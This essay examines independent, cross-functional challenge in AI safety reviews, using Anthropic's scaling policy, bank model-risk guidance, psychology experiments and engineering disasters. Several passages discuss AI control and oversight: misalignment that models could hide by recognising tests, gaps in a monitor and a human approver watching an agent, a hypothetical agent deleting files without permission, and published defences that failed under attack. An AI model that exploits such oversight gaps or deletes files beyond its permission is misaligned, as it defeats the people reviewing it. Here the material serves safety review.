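# Cross-functional red-teaming and independent challenge in AI safety review

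## What is independent challenge in an AI safety review?

In a safety review, an organisation decides whether the risk of training, using or releasing an AI system is acceptable. The decision depends on an argument, because testers can record what a model did in a few thousand trials, but the organisation has to infer what the model will do over months of use by people it does not know. Independent challenge is the critical examination of that argument by people who did not build the system or write the argument, and who do not report to those who did. It is cross-functional when the challengers come from several specialisms, mainly technical, operational, security and human-factors work.

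### The decision and its documents

A company may face the question for the same model before a large training run, again before its own staff use it, and again before customers get it. Internal use matters because a model that writes a company's code or runs its experiments can do damage without being released to the public. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Claude developer's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, therefore covers every public model and certain internal ones.

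A review is based on test results. Developers publish many of these in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, behaviour and safeguards. A risk report is a developer's written assessment of the risks its models pose and the measures against those risks. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

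Anthropic issues a system card with each new model but a risk report only every three to six months. It commits to describing in the risk report its threat models (specific ways a model might cause harm), the evidence on what its models can and tend to do, the measures in place, and the remaining risk. It also commits to explaining whether and why it believes the benefits justify that risk, so the review ends with a value judgement as well as a technical finding.

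Such a document can contain a lot of argument. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the core of the chapter on misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend) is a series of eight numbered claims, much like a safety case. Among them are the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has yet noticed is very unlikely, and that the company's account of the possible threats is sufficient. A list of limitations follows, including the possibility that models recognise tests as tests more often than the company believes. Challengers look for links between limitations like this one and the main claims. If models do recognise tests more often, their good behaviour under test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, which weakens the company's assessment of its models' alignment, one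 of its grounds for thinking hidden misalignment unlikely.

Some of the judgements are admittedly subjective. An older version of the policy required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model crossed a certain threshold of ability in AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, according to the company's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It conceded that confidence on this point was getting harder to reach and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

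### Who writes, checks and approves

Anthropic's own subject experts assess the risks and draft the risk report. Colleagues then criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the model, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must themselves approve the report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to dangers that other developers' models create anyway.

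A full outside review is required in fewer cases. The company must commission one if the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would think important. The trust can also ask for one. The reviewers judge whether the report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is, say where they disagree, and recommend ways to lower the risk. They may publish their criticism, but they have no veto. The company has gone beyond this minimum. Most recently, it gave a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access close to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

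All this is one company's procedure. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first. Their rules about who checks whom may differ.

The routine check at Anthropic, then, is criticism by colleagues. The policy does not say which part of the company they must work in, so their feedback may or may not count as independent challenge. For example, a researcher's comments on her own manager's draft do not count, however sharp they are.

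### Two senses of red-teaming

Red-teaming means deliberately looking for failures. In the narrow sense, a red team probes a model, usually a finished one, for harmful behaviour. In the broad sense, it challenges the assumptions of a plan, perhaps before anyone has built anything.

The broad sense has military roots. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the word to Kriegsspiel, an early nineteenth-century tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for the Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with a red team playing the Soviet Union. Playing the enemy well exposes weaknesses in one's own side's plan, and institutions were later set up for this purpose. Israeli intelligence created a unit to argue against prevailing assumptions after the Yom Kippur War of 1973.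 In the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to question assumptions and bring contrary views into planning. Simulated attacks had by then also spread to computer security, where the National Security Agency used red teams from the 1980s to look for weaknesses in classified systems. Majumdar and colleagues' history relies in places on popular accounts, so it is safer as an outline than as a source of dates.

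Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies mostly kept the narrow sense of red-teaming, testing something that already exists, and so miss the early criticism that red-teaming was meant to supply. The researchers propose red-teaming at seven stages of a system's life, from inception to retirement, as well as probing the model itself. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, how an adversary might repurpose the system, and what the system must never be allowed to do. At the design stage, it would question the designers' assumptions about users, who may come to rely on the system too much.

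This is a position paper, not a survey. It cites two 2024 sources for its claim that many AI companies test only what they have already built, a post by Anthropic and an article about OpenAI. Later usage partly supports the claim. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic mostly uses "red-teaming" to mean attempts to get past a model's safeguards, though it also plans to use red-teaming to test its own methods of auditing models. The policy also includes the broader activity, in the form of criticism of the risk report's reasoning, but Anthropic calls this feedback and does not give it the adversarial brief that "red-teaming" implies.

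Neither activity can replace the other. Suppose a company lets an AI agent change its software, and argues that this is safe because a monitor flags risky actions and a staff member approves or refuses each one. Testers can probe the model to find out which risky actions it attempts, but this won't show them whether the staff read what they approve.

### Effective challenge

The most useful account of what makes this kind of criticism work comes from banking. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7, was issued by the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It told banks how to handle the risk of relying on models, meaning quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. A model can do harm because it contains errors, or because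 people use a sound model for something it does not suit. The regulators' guiding principle was "effective challenge", which they defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and get the appropriate changes made.

Effective challenge depends on three conditions:

- **Incentive.** Challengers need a reason to look hard. The regulators thought that this reason grows stronger with more separation between the challenge and the development of the model, and with pay and a company culture that support criticism.
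- **Competence.** Challengers need the technical knowledge and modelling skill to analyse the thing in front of them.
- **Influence.** Challengers need explicit authority, stature in the organisation and the backing of senior managers, so that somebody acts on what they find.

A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch has a motive not to look for faults. One who lacks the skill looks but doesn't find them, and one who lacks influence reports them but the launch goes ahead anyway. Independence mostly concerns incentives, so a fully independent challenge can still achieve nothing if the reviewer lacks skill or influence.

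In its covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve said that the people who validate a model should generally have no stake in whether it passes. But it accepted that developers and users may be the best people to do some of the checking, provided that an independent party critically reviews their work and adds its own checks. The Federal Reserve and OCC had stronger doubts about relying on a model's users as critics, because users question the parts of a model that affect their own results or pay and are less likely to object to errors in their favour. A product team waiting for a new AI model is in a similar position.

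The OCC withdrew the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026 in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), when it joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in issuing a replacement. The Federal Reserve cited fifteen years of supervisory experience and advances in modelling. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), keeps effective challenge but changes its conditions. They are now appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. Competence and influence are almost unchanged, but independence has replaced incentive, and the description no longer mentions pay or culture. The regulators now add that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review and not on organisational structure, which leaves banks freer to decide where to place reviewers.

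The new guidance is also weaker, since supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. It excludes generative and agentic AI (systems that produce content or carry out tasks with some autonomy) on the grounds that they are new and changing fast. The OCC says the agencies plan to request information on how banks use such systems. For now, effective challenge applies to the makers of large AI models only by analogy.

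The analogy is imperfect because a developer who argues that a catastrophe is very unlikely has no record of outcomes to check the claim against. A bank can compare a credit model's forecasts with the defaults that follow, and so learn whether the model was wrong and its critics were right. The Federal Reserve told banks that lacked the data for the usual checks to pay even more attention to a model's limitations. For AI companies, that lack of data is close to the normal case. The regulators also based their three conditions on supervisory experience, not trials, so the conditions are informed advice.

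### What each specialism knows

Competence is not a single thing. Take again the agent that changes a company's software under a monitor and a human approver.

Technical specialists, mainly machine-learning researchers and engineers, know how the team trained and tested the model and how far the test results generalize. They count it as a failure when the model or monitor does not perform as assumed in the argument, for instance when the monitor misses a type of harmful action that its tests did not include.

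Operational specialists know how the system runs from day to day, including its load, its updates, who is on duty and what happens when something breaks. They consider a safeguard to have failed if it doesn't work when it is needed, regardless of its test scores. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of failed updates, after which a system should keep partly working rather than collapse. A monitor would fail in this sense if a faulty update switched it off without alerting anyone.

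Security specialists start by assuming an opponent, who may be an outsider, an employee or, in some threat models, the AI system itself. They count it as a failure if someone could get access or do something that the design forbids, even if nobody has tried. A gap that random use would expose once in a million uses still matters, because an attacker will look for it.

Human-factors specialists study how people perceive, decide and act when they work with technical systems. They consider a design to have failed if it leads a reasonable, competent person into error. Majumdar and colleagues point out that monitoring systems often raise false alarms, and the resulting alert fatigue can cause people to miss a real incident. An approver who has seen five hundred harmless alerts may well click through the next one.

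A monitor that catches 99 of 100 harmful actions in a test could therefore satisfy the technical specialist but none of her colleagues. Majumdar and colleagues would divide the work differently, adding policy experts, ethicists and people who know the field in which customers will use the system.

### What a challenge can achieve

When people say a challenge "worked", they may mean different things. It may have found a new risk, as when the human-factors specialist points out that approvers click out of habit, a danger nobody had listed. It may have corrected a wrong estimate, as when a technical reviewer shows that the figure of 99 in 100 came from easy cases and that 80 is closer to the truth. Or it may have changed a decision, as when the company confines the agent to test machines until it has redesigned the approval step.

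Each of these results can occur without the others. A team can add twenty unimportant hazards to a list. A corrected estimate may leave the risk on the same side of the threshold. Corrections can also lower the estimate, as when a reviewer shows that a danger is smaller than the company feared and that an expensive safeguard does nothing. Executives can delay a launch because of bad publicity when nobody has learned anything new about the model.

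Evidence that a method of challenge helps people find risks does not show that it helps them estimate those risks or influence decisions. If mixed teams list more hazards in an experiment, that is a reason to think they are better at finding risks, but not that they judge the size of a risk more accurately. A study of forecasting accuracy is evidence about estimates, but it is little evidence of whether a chief executive with a launch date would listen. Learning about decisions requires records of what organisations did after a warning. The bank regulators' definition of effective challenge requires influence on decisions, so a reviewer who was right but whom everyone ignored does not meet it.

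## Why do people who know a system well miss its faults?

Bank regulators describe a good challenger as someone who is skilled, has a reason to look hard and can get things changed. An engineer who built the system may fit this description, since she knows it better than anyone else and may want to find its faults before customers do. But in experiments, capable people who are trying their best still overlook things in material they know well. They do so for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

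### A known solution hides a better one

In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all solvable by the same method. The next two puzzles also had a shorter solution, but over 80% of the participants kept using the long one. When he set a puzzle that only the short method would solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of a control group who had not done the practice puzzles. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

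Luchins's participants had learned their trick minutes earlier. In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) looked for the same effect in people with years of training. They showed 34 strong chess players a position and asked for the shortest way to win, with no time limit. One solution was smothered mate, a five-move sequence that young players learn early. The other was less familiar and took three moves. Players who missed the shorter solution then saw the same position with one piece moved, so that smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this second version. The table gives the share of each group who found the three-move solution.

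| Players | Both solutions available | Only the shorter solution available |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | – |
| International Masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | – | 63% |
| Class B | – | 13% |
| Class C (average players) | – | 0% |

Every player who missed the three-move win found it once the familiar solution was removed, so they all had the knowledge they needed. When that solution, smothered mate, was available, Masters did about as well as Class B players did without it. That is a drop of three standard deviations in skill, a gap at which the weaker player would normally have almost no chance of winning a game. The groups had only six to eleven players each, but the researchers found drops of similar size with other chess problems.

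These players kept searching after they found the first answer, and all of them said they were looking for a shorter one. Those who failed gave up after eight or nine seconds, about as long as the successful players searched. Their first answer, smothered mate, did win the game, so nothing prompted them to keep looking.

In a companion paper, *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), the same researchers tracked players' eye movements. The players' eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the solution they already had, even while they believed they were looking for another. The effect persisted after the familiar solution was removed. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, the researchers' later summary, reports that players who had first seen that solution then needed 78 seconds to find the short one, while similar players who had never seen it needed 37.

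Knowing the answer makes the problem look easy. Bilalić and his colleagues showed both solutions to twelve other strong players and asked how many of their peers would find the shorter one. They guessed that 59% of Candidate Masters would, but none did. One of them said, "No Master would miss [the shorter solution] in this position." A manager who has already been told about a fault may be just as wrong about how easily her staff would have spotted it.

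Someone who has written a safety argument is in a similar position to the chess players, because she already has an answer that seems to work. Take the AI agent from the previous section, which changes a company's software under a monitor and a human approver. If asked how it could fail, its designer is likely to think of the monitor missing something or the approver making a mistake. She may not think of actions that never reach the monitor. This is an extrapolation from chess, where the search took seconds and the right answer was beyond dispute. A safety review can take weeks, which gives people more chances to break away from their first idea but also more time to get attached to it.

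### Writers overlook errors in their own text

Psychologists have tested the common belief that people are bad at proofreading their own work. Students spent half an hour writing an essay about student life. Twenty minutes later, they checked their own essay, another student's essay, or another student's essay after first reading a clean copy. Typical errors were slips such as "student like" for "student life". The students caught fewer errors in their own essays than in essays they had never seen.

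However, participants caught more errors in a stranger's essay if they had read an error-free copy first, so some familiarity helped. The researchers repeated the experiment with two weeks between writing and checking, and concluded that writers probably miss errors in their own essays because they know the text extremely well, not because they wrote it.

Authors may well fill in missing premises from memory, as they do with misspelled words, although finding a misspelled word is a much simpler task. Suppose an author writes in a risk report that a monitor checks all of an agent's actions. She means all actions in the main code repository, and she reads the sentence that way each time. A colleague from another team might ask what "all" covers. If the result about clean copies also applies here, that colleague will do better with a good briefing on the system than with none.

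### Experts filter out what they are not looking for

A reviewer who has never seen the document can still miss something because she is looking for something else. In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 experienced radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. In the last case, the researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review of why radiologists make mistakes. Eye tracking showed that twelve of the radiologists had looked straight at it. Failing to notice something visible but unexpected while focusing on a task is called inattentional blindness.

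Robson and Tangen (2023) point out in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* that none of the non-experts in the gorilla study noticed the gorilla, though the study is often told as a story about the blindness of experts. Their own experiment is a better test of whether expertise can make people more likely to miss things. They asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to compare pairs of prints, and hid a gorilla in the last pair. When the gorilla was small and near the edge, six of 20 analysts and four of 20 novices noticed it, which is no significant difference. When it was large and blended into the ridges of the whole print, two of 20 analysts noticed it, compared with nine of 20 novices.

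The analysts missed the large gorilla even though they spent about twice as long on that pair as the novices did. They were also much more accurate, getting 93% of their comparisons right while the novices got 69%. Robson and Tangen think the analysts' training explains both results. Analysts learn to ignore variations in pressure and ink because these don't help identify whose finger made the print, and the gorilla looked like such a variation. The evidence is weak, though, because the difference between the groups was no longer significant when the researchers counted only participants who mentioned the gorilla without a follow-up question.

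It is uncertain how much inattentional blindness matters outside the laboratory. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 articles and found that most did not clearly show that inattentional blindness, rather than another lapse, had caused the errors. The review also describes a hospital study which suggests that people find more faults when told what to look for, though it does not establish the psychological cause. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading of brain scans missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients known to have them. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients.

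When training or experience doesn't help people notice the unexpected, Hults and colleagues suggest a further review by someone with different expectations or a different task, to whom the overlooked thing would be relevant. For example, a machine-learning researcher checking a monitor's detection rate has no reason to look at the staff rota, but an operations manager will look there first and may see that nobody is on duty to receive the monitor's alerts at weekends.

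### People test a belief with cases that fit it

In the cases so far, observers missed something that was in front of them. A reviewer often also has to decide which evidence to collect, and her beliefs affect that choice.

In the classic experiment, published in 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he would tell them whether each set obeyed the rule. They were to announce the rule when they felt sure. Many guessed that the numbers had to go up in twos, and tried sets such as 8, 10, 12. Wason said yes each time, and their confidence grew. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six of the 29 got it right without first announcing a wrong rule. A student who tried 1, 2, 10 would have learned at once that the numbers did not have to go up in twos.

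Wason took this as a failure to try to eliminate one's own hypothesis, and the experiment became a standard example of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. In 1987, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha disputed that reading. They argued that Wason's students were testing cases in which they expected the answer yes, and that this "positive test strategy" is often sensible. A positive test can refute a hypothesis. If the true rule had been "even numbers going up in twos", a student who believed in any numbers going up in twos might have tried 1, 3, 5 and been told no. And when what one is looking for is rare, one usually learns more by checking where one expects to find it than by checking elsewhere. Positive tests failed in Wason's task because his rule was much broader than the students' guesses, so every set that fitted a guess also fitted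 the rule.

On this view, the students went wrong less because they wanted to be right than because they used a good general method where it couldn't work. A safety reviewer doesn't know in advance whether the method will work in her case. Suppose a team believes that its agent deletes files without permission only when tidying a directory. The team sets the agent many tidying tasks, sees some deletions, and designs a safeguard for those tasks. If the agent also deletes files while fixing bugs, none of these tests will reveal it. This can happen even if nobody on the team is biased in the ordinary sense. The team needs someone who has a different belief about when the agent misbehaves and will therefore run different tests.

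Klayman and Ha's argument is about how people search for evidence, so it does not excuse how they treat evidence once they have it. Bilalić and colleagues cite experiments in which people accepted weaker evidence for their own view than against it. They suggest that confirmation bias may have the same origin as the chess players' failure, because the first idea directs attention towards whatever agrees with it. They present this as a hypothesis for future research, so it is too early to treat the two effects as one.

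### Deviations come to look normal

Organisations can also get used to a fault they have seen. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her history of the decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. Hot gas had escaped through a joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed in one of the booster rockets.

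Engineers first found an O-ring eroded by hot gas after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any erosion. They studied the damage, found reasons to believe that it would stay within limits and that a second ring would hold if the first failed, and accepted the risk. When erosion appeared on later flights, they already had an explanation and a precedent. By 1985, damage that would have alarmed them in 1981 was familiar. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers and managers mostly followed their organisation's rules. Each decision looked reasonable given the one before it, and few people checked the latest one against the original design.

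Safe flights were weaker evidence than they seemed. If a fault has a one in twenty chance of causing a disaster on each flight, there is still about a 60% chance that ten flights will all end safely. An AI company could make the same error with a monitor that sometimes goes offline for an hour. After several harmless outages, staff may start to treat them as routine, although they have learned only that the agent did nothing harmful during those hours.

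Vaughan's account rests on one case, which she reconstructed when everyone knew how it had ended. It shows in detail how a group of competent people can slide into accepting a serious danger. But organisations often make exceptions to their own rules, and the ones that turn out well are rarely studied, so her account can't establish how often groups do this or how many accepted deviations were safe.

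### Factory auditors who return

Most of this evidence comes from short laboratory tasks or a single disaster. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) provides evidence from a setting closer to routine review. It analyses 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors visited suppliers of well-known brands and checked them against codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours, wages and fire exits.

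In about 15% of the audits, at least one member of the team had audited the same factory before. These teams reported 4% fewer violations than teams of newcomers, about 6.2 per audit against an average of 6.5. The researchers had predicted this, arguing that a returning auditor tends to look again at the problems she found last time and may come to see things as the managers do.

General improvement at the factories should not account for the extra drop in violations when an auditor returned. Factories' records did improve over time, with nearly one violation fewer at the second audit than at the first, and nearly three fewer at the fourth. But Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself over time and allowed for the number of earlier audits. They also allowed for follow-up audits, which cover less. The company does not seem to have sent returning auditors to the better factories,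 either. It told the researchers that it chose teams by language and availability, and made sure that each had a qualified leader.

Other explanations are possible. Managers may have learned what a particular auditor checks and fixed those things before she returned, in which case some of the missing violations no longer existed. A returning auditor may also know the site well enough to recognise that an apparent violation isn't one. The study has no independent count of the true violations, so a lower number could mean a less thorough audit or a more accurate one. Friendship with the managers, or even bribery, would produce the same pattern. Short and colleagues say they cannot identify the mechanism or rule out unmeasured factors, and they call for randomised experiments.

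The effect is also small, at about one violation in every three audits. An effect of that size justifies changing auditors when it costs little, but it doesn't support the idea that people who know a place are blind to its problems.

### What familiarity is worth

Several of these studies contain evidence that experience helps. All six grandmasters found the three-move win, and across the whole group stronger players were less likely to get stuck. Hults and colleagues report that 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard in a simulated traffic stop, compared with 33% of experienced officers. In the factory study, the number of violations reported rose with the auditors' years of service, although each extra year added less. Teams that had completed more training courses also reported more violations.

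These results concern experience in a field, whereas the chess players had trouble because they knew a particular solution, the essay writers because they knew a particular text, and the factory auditors perhaps because they knew a particular site. A reviewer who is an expert in the field and new to the case might avoid this trouble, but would lack what people learn by working on the case, such as which parts have failed before and which figures in a report are estimates.

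Accountants have argued about this trade-off for decades. In many countries, the partner who leads a company's audit must hand over to another partner after a fixed number of years. Supporters of the rule expect the newcomer to bring a fresh view, while opponents expect the loss of knowledge about the client to outweigh that benefit. The evidence does not clearly favour either side.

Some of the best support for rotation comes from *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014), which used Chinese data on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors get clients to make to their accounts. Adjustments were more frequent in the new partner's first year and in the old partner's last year. A fresh view cannot explain the increase in the last year, because the old partner already knew the client well. A more likely reason is that he knew a colleague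 would soon look at his work. Lennox and colleagues mention this "peer review effect" as one of the benefits that supporters of rotation claim. If the effect is real, the prospect of a review can improve an argument before any reviewer reads it.

*Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (Litt, Sharma and colleagues, 2014) reported that the quality of clients' financial reports was lower in a new partner's first two years than in the old partner's last two, particularly at larger clients. At audit firms outside the four biggest, these problems lasted at least three years. This is the opposite of a fresh-view benefit, and would be expected if new partners need time to understand a complicated business.

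Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2020), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used American data from 2008 to 2014, covering 3,300 clients and 2,385 mandatory partner changes, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2020). They found no sign that audits get worse the longer a partner stays, and little evidence that a new partner's fresh view improves them. The one exception was that, in the first two years after a change, companies more often announced corrections to accounts they had already published. New partners may have been finding their predecessors' mistakes, which would be a benefit of rotation. Gipper and colleagues also found that audit firms let the next partner shadow the current one before the handover. A partner who has done this starts with more knowledge, but has probably also absorbed some of the predecessor's assumptions.

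The studies disagree partly because they use different indicators of audit quality, none of which directly measures missed errors. They also examine a mild form of change, since a new partner may work at the same audit firm and inherit its earlier work. For an AI company, the safest inference is that replacing experienced reviewers with newcomers would lose something valuable, and that adding a newcomer to the existing team would avoid that loss.

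### Familiarity and self-interest

Besides bringing a fresh view, a change of reviewer can break up a comfortable relationship. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* found that partners who returned to a former client after the compulsory break treated that client more favourably than other partners treated theirs. Clients were also more likely to get their old partner back if the replacement had required larger adjustments shortly before the break ended. Habits of attention can't easily explain this second finding. It seems more likely that some clients wanted a more lenient auditor.

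Familiarity and self-interest can both lead a reviewer to approve a faulty argument, but self-interest doesn't explain the chess players' mistake, because they gained nothing by overlooking a quicker win. In the factory study, the drop when auditors returned was separate from the drop when the factory or its agent paid for the audit, which suggests that familiarity matters even when payment is held constant.

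The direction of a team's errors may help to show whether they come from incentives or familiarity. Someone who wants a launch to go ahead will tend to miss reasons against it, while someone who is merely too used to the system could also miss reasons for the launch, or a cheaper safeguard that would work better. If a team's past estimates were too high about as often as they were too low, its incentives are probably not the main problem.

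With AI systems, it is hard to tell whether designers miss faults because of familiarity or incentives. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that most of twelve published defences for language models did badly under outside testing, although their designers had generally judged them strong. The designers may have been unable to imagine attacks unlike the ones they expected. They also had results to publish, and the outside team may have put more effort into finding failures.

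A company that confuses the problem of familiarity with the problem of incentives may choose a remedy that doesn't fix the one it has. If it passes a risk report to another team whose bonuses depend on the same launch, the new readers have the same incentive as the people who wrote it. Hiring an outside reviewer with no stake in the launch reduces the incentive problem, but if the company keeps her for years, by her fifth report on the same family of models she may know the argument nearly as well as the people who wrote it.

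## How do divisions between disciplines hide risks?

A team can miss a fault even if every member is honest, new to the case and good at her job. Sometimes each member knows part of what matters, but they never put the parts together. At other times each specialist's analysis depends on an assumption outside her field that nobody checks.

### Facts that nobody pools

Psychologists call a problem a hidden profile when a group can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each member holds alone. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, explained the idea with three people choosing between two options, one with seven arguments for it and the other with four. The same numbers could arise in a safety review. Suppose three specialists must decide whether to launch an AI agent, with seven reasons to delay and four to launch, all equally weighty.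 The product team's briefing gave everyone the four reasons to launch, but only one of the reasons to delay is known to all three.

| Specialist | Reasons to delay that she knows | Reasons to launch that she knows |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 1, 2, 3 | A, B, C, D |
| Operational | 1, 4, 5 | A, B, C, D |
| Human factors | 1, 6, 7 | A, B, C, D |
| All three together | 1 to 7 | A, B, C, D |

If each specialist knows the same four reasons to launch but only three of the seven reasons to delay, each will arrive at the review in favour of launching. If they told one another everything they knew, they would see that there are more reasons to delay than to launch, and they would delay.

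Stasser and Titus predicted that discussion often wouldn't solve the problem. People tend to bring up facts that support the view they already hold. Also, a fact that three people know is more likely to come up than a fact that only one person knows. Suppose each specialist has a one-in-three chance of mentioning any given fact she knows. A fact known to all three then comes up with a probability of 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, while a fact known to one comes up 33% of the time. On average, the group will hear 2.8 of the four reasons to launch and 2.7 of the seven reasons to delay, even if members don't favor facts that support their own preferences.

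To test the prediction, Stasser and Titus asked students in groups of four to choose one of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while his rivals had four of each. In some groups, every member read the complete profiles. In others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, although together the four members had the complete profiles. The researchers warned all the students that other members might have information they lacked. A won in 83% of the 18 groups with complete profiles and in 18% of the 38 groups with divided ones.

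Discussion sometimes made matters worse. In the version where each member's information favoured candidate B, 61% of the students preferred him before the discussion and 75% afterwards. Groups whose members arrived split between B and C did not do significantly better, although Stasser and Titus had expected them to. The seven groups that chose A despite divided information all had at least two members who had favoured him from the start. Disagreement among reviewers may therefore achieve little if none of them begins with the right answer.

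A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 such studies by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had full information (also cited in Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024, *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*). *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the meta-analysis, decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with information coverage, the extent to which members brought out the facts that only one of them held. The correlation was 0.25 for discussion focus, the extent to which the talk concentrated on those facts. Squaring these figures shows that coverage is associated with about 31% of the variation in decision quality and focus with about 6%. It seems to matter more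 that every specialist's facts come up at all than that the group dwells on them. But these are correlations, and a more capable group may both share more and decide better.

Groups can still fail when members share everything they know, because people judge new facts in light of the preference they came with. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason even with full disclosure. They also describe an experiment in which 7% of groups solved the problem when they began with preferences. When groups exchanged facts first, 40% solved it, so most still failed.

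Self-interest does not explain these failures. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, experimenters gave all members the same goals and paid them for good choices, yet most groups still chose the worse option. Familiarity among members can even help. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the culprit in a crime. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups that included people who knew one another did better when each member had clues the others lacked. A company that brings in newcomers for a fresh view may therefore make it harder for colleagues to share what they know.

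A company does not solve the problem just by giving the discussion to AI systems. *HiddenBench* (2025) tested groups of agents running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from that year, and found that they failed in the same way as human groups, even when the researchers varied the instructions. Newer models may do better.

In all these experiments, the researchers designed the tasks so that the facts known to every member would mislead the group. In ordinary decisions, such facts may usually point the right way, so the failure rates don't show how often real safety reviews go wrong. Most participants also had no expertise and no reason to expect any from the others. Nicholson and colleagues list a study in which groups shared more and decided better when members knew who had which information, as specialists with job titles usually do. Even on the misleading tasks, 23 of the 44 groups that Sharika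 and colleagues analysed chose the right candidate.

### What Boeing's engineers assumed about pilots

Pooling facts does not help if nobody has discovered the important one. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people after an automatic system repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The assessment of that system depended on an assumption about how pilots would behave.

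The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down during normal flight.

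Boeing's engineers considered this danger and rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", a less severe class than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). They reasoned that pilots would quickly notice the nose going down, correct it with the controls and, if it kept happening, follow a procedure they had memorised for a runaway stabilizer. A hazard's severity rating determines the safety requirements for the equipment, the pilots' procedures and their training, so this assumption about pilots' behaviour helped to determine how reliable the equipment had to be.

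Boeing tested the assumption by putting pilots in a simulator and moving the tail as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the failed sensor that might cause the movement. In a real failure, the same bad reading also makes the pilot's control column shake, as a warning of a stall, and brings up alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagree. Pilots in the air therefore had to deal with several problems at once, instead of the single one tested in the simulator.

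In both crashes and on an earlier flight of the Indonesian aircraft, the pilots did not react as Boeing had assumed. The crew of the earlier flight eventually switched off the automatic movement and landed safely, after going through three checklists, so the assumed response was possible. But Boeing could not count on it. On the next flight, with a different crew, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes before the aircraft hit the sea.

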